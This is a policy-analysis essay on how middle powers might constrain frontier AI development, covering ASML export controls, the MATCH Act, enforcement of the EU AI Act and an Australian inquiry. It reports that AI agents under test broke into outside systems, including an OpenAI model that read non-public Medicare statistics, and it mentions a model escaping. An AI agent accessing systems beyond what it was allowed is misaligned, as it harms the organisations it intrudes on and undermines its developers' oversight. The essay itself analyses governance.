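ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and it expected the export restrictions in force in early 2024 to reduce its sales there by 10 to 15%. But its sales to China rose from about €7 billion in 2023 to about €10 billion in 2024, because Chinese companies rushed to buy the machines they could still get. In 2025 China accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue, or about €10.8 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML would have sold more without the controls, but nobody can measure well how much more.

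RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* attributes the repeated Dutch restrictions on ASML's exports to years of American pressure. The Dutch government says it acted for its own security, and it may have acted for both reasons. The Netherlands gave up far more than any signatory of an AI declaration has, but it did so with the United States and against China. This is good evidence that a small supplier can hold back a large country, but weak evidence that it would hold back its main ally.

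The Netherlands is now resisting a further American demand. The MATCH Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines. If they did not, the United States would enforce the restrictions itself, under a rule that extends its export controls to foreign products made with American technology. The bill could also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to China.

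Servicing gives the Netherlands more leverage over China than new sales do. Two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance the output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, IO+ reports. ASML's finance chief said that a full servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15%. On 2025 figures, that is €4.6 to €4.9 billion a year.

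The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December 2026. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France also backed the Dutch, though its trade minister promised not to "react impulsively". The bill had not passed by then, so it is too early to say whether the resistance has worked.

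The Dutch government also has to worry about Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 it took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers on several continents soon ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

To slow American labs, the Netherlands would have to stop ASML's deliveries to the chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that supply the labs, which buy no machines from ASML themselves. That would be much harder than refusing to join an American measure. It would cut off ASML's biggest customers and eventually disrupt the supply of phones, cars and hospital equipment. The United States could then retaliate directly, because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San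 Diego. Dutch ministers have some freedom to delay and bargain with Washington, but they can probably do very little to impose restraint on it.

### When a company obeys and when it leaves

A state with a large market can impose conditions on companies without stopping any supplies. A company usually accepts a rule if it earns more from the market than the rule costs.

Suppose a lab earns $3 billion a year in profit in the European Union (the amounts here are invented). If the EU requires tests that cost $300 million, the lab will pay for them. If the EU instead tells the lab to stop training larger models anywhere, which would cost it $20 billion, the lab will leave Europe and keep training. The EU can therefore obtain concessions that cost the lab up to about $3 billion a year, but not a long pause.

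A jurisdiction's rule spreads abroad when companies find it awkward to run separate versions of their business, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. This should work fairly well for rules on testing AI models, since a lab normally trains one model for the whole world and cannot make it safe only in Europe. It works less well for rules on features that a company can switch off by country.

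Italy showed in 2023 how quickly losing market access can change a lab's conduct. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI made these changes because it wanted access to the Italian market and they cost little.

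Companies withhold products when a rule is unclear or expensive to follow and they can separate that market from the rest. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries but kept it out of the EU for another two months while it answered the Irish regulator's questions. In July 2024 Meta said it would not give the EU its next models that handle both images and text, because the rules were too unpredictable, but it continued developing them for everyone else. European customers suffered much of the harm, and they would suffer more of it if they lost a model that their competitors or attackers could still use.

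### The EU's AI Act

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These are the models behind chatbots and AI agents. Since August 2025, their developers have had to provide technical documents, follow a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from hackers and report serious incidents. Developers have extra time to comply for models that were already on sale before that date.

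The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a lab with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

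A rich lab might prefer such a fine to a long delay, so the Commission's power to remove a model from the market matters more. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

The EU has postponed some of the Act, but not the duties on general-purpose models. A package of amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. From December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

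The Commission used its new powers on 29 August to send companies two sets of binding questions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, for developers of advanced models, covered security, outside testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes this second set as being about safety, but Mondaq's account is more detailed. Chinese companies were among the recipients. In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers, and it does not appear to have fined anyone since.

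Anthropic and OpenAI were among those asked about safety. Their agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models at that stage. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that it would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A court may have to decide whether it does.

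On this reading, the Commission can act only after a test has gone wrong. It can still influence training indirectly, because a lab that wants to sell a model in Europe must eventually show how it assessed the risks. OpenAI announced its August pause eleven days before the Commission sent its questions, so the questions cannot have caused the pause.

The Commission has limited means to watch companies that employ thousands. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission added 38 people to the AI Office in August for this work. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will respond. Trump has objected to earlier European fines on American technology companies, and in December 2025 his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States.

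The Commission has fined American companies regardless. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a law other than the AI Act, and in September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services. This is an encouraging precedent for the AI Act, though changing search results in Europe costs Google much less than it would cost a lab to stop training a model.

### Australia's inquiry into OpenAI

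Australia had a stronger grievance than most countries. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read non-public statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly listed email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the model had not seen any personal health records.

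A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in to apologise, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon said agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. He agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

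The inquiry obtained information, an apology and some promises. Kwon said OpenAI would now warn anyone affected at once, even if it did not yet understand what had happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours the week before, whereas it had taken at least ten days to tell the federal government about the Medicare breach after learning of it. Embarrassment in Australia probably contributed to the change, but OpenAI was also under pressure in the United States at the time.

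The Australian government is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one. Reporting would cost OpenAI little compared with the review it is already conducting, which uses about 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. The law would still help Australia because it would cover companies less willing to disclose incidents. But it would depend on companies noticing what their agents had done and admitting it.

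Australia has also been investigating whether OpenAI broke the law. Australian hacking laws can apply to foreigners who break into computers in Australia, but a prosecutor must generally show that a person intended the access. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the model to enter Medicare's portal. A law that made developers liable for damage by their agents, regardless of intent, would be easier to apply. In this case the damages might be small, since the model took only statistics.

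Australia has jurisdiction over the harm but not over the training. Its inspectors cannot enter a data centre in Texas, and its parliament cannot compel Altman to fly to Sydney. Australia could block ChatGPT, but OpenAI would lose only a market of about 28 million people. The Labor government also has a reason not to block it, because it wants American AI companies to invest in Australia. Foreign governments can make an incident more expensive for a lab, which gives the lab some reason to prevent the next one. If many of them claimed damages for every breach, careless training would become costly, even though none of them could stop it.

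### A coalition of middle powers

Several groups have proposed that "middle powers", influential states such as France, Japan and South Korea, pool their leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes the fairly common view that no middle power can match the AI capabilities of the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep some control over their technology.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is more pessimistic. It predicts that the superpowers will race to build superintelligence and that no middle power can stop them alone. A middle power may then back one superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI and respects its ally's independence. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager". Its forecasts assume that AI will soon automate most AI research, so that the leader's advantage keeps growing, and the paper accepts that they are less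 reliable if progress levels off first.

The same researchers later designed an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous research, members would raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

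The two thresholds are easier to meet than they sound, but only if the right countries join. The EU and India together have about 21% of the world's GDP and 23% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30% of GDP but only about 9% of the population. Unless many poorer countries joined, the agreement would therefore need India, which has joined Pax Silica and wants American investment. An agreement that started with only the EU and India would lack Taiwan's processors and South Korea's memory.

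Under the proposal, members would share the harm from retaliation, but the United States could try to prevent that by dealing with them one at a time. It could offer South Korea lower tariffs if it left and threaten to withhold arms from Taiwan if it stayed. Heavy penalties for leaving would help hold the group together but discourage countries from joining. The designers' best answer is that leaders who fear extinction or permanent domination would be hard to bribe. Few leaders have shown such fear, since the countries that signed the calls of autumn 2026 did not even ask for a pause.

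The United States has drafted a letter warning 35 countries that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with joining rival groups, according to The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The warning is aimed at China's new organisation for AI cooperation, which Kazakhstan has joined as well as Pax Silica. A coalition that restricted exports to American labs would surely provoke a stronger response.

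The proposal also assumes that a superpower would stop racing to build superintelligence rather than lose trade. That is plausible while superintelligence seems distant. If American or Chinese leaders came to believe that they could build it within two years and gain a permanent advantage, they might accept any embargo until then. The designers acknowledge this problem and rely on acting early, with military force in self-defence as the last resort. But the threat of force is hard to believe, because hardly any member could attack an American data centre and all of them would have to fear retaliation.

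MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), avoids much of this difficulty by including the superpowers. It relies on a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in or restrain all other countries. Members would gather their AI chips in monitored data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help disable its chips, and could face sanctions or sabotage if it then raced to develop more advanced AI.

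MIRI concedes that countries outside the agreement could attract researchers and undercut companies inside it, and that small states might find the cost of monitoring too high. It proposes that wealthier members pay more and that all members get computing power for safe uses. These are sensible ways to keep small countries in, but MIRI does not explain how those countries could persuade the United States and China to join.

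Forethought, a research group, recommends that middle powers use the same leverage for nearly the opposite purpose. They would help the United States compete with China and demand access to frontier AI in return. If the United States refused, Forethought says they should be prepared to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. It also recommends that they ask for a pause if one country came close to dominating the world, but thinks the United States might refuse.

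A country that promises to supply chips in exchange for access cannot also threaten to withhold them over safety. Most governments would be more tempted by access, which would directly benefit their own companies and armies, than by a pause, which would benefit every country whether or not it had helped bring it about. Forethought warns that the bargaining power of other countries will decline as the United States pulls ahead, so a government that uses it to gain access now may have little left to press for restraint later.

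Reed reports that Leicht prefers that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* also recommends that middle powers share development costs. If they succeeded, they would have a frontier lab that they could offer to pause, but they would also add another competitor to the race.

A coalition that wanted to restrict chips could at least cover the financial losses. Replacing all of ASML's revenue for a year would cost the EU and India less than 0.2% of their combined GDP, and they could promise the money in advance so that the Dutch government would not have to bear the cost alone. The American troops in South Korea and the weapons that the United States sells to Taiwan would be harder to replace.
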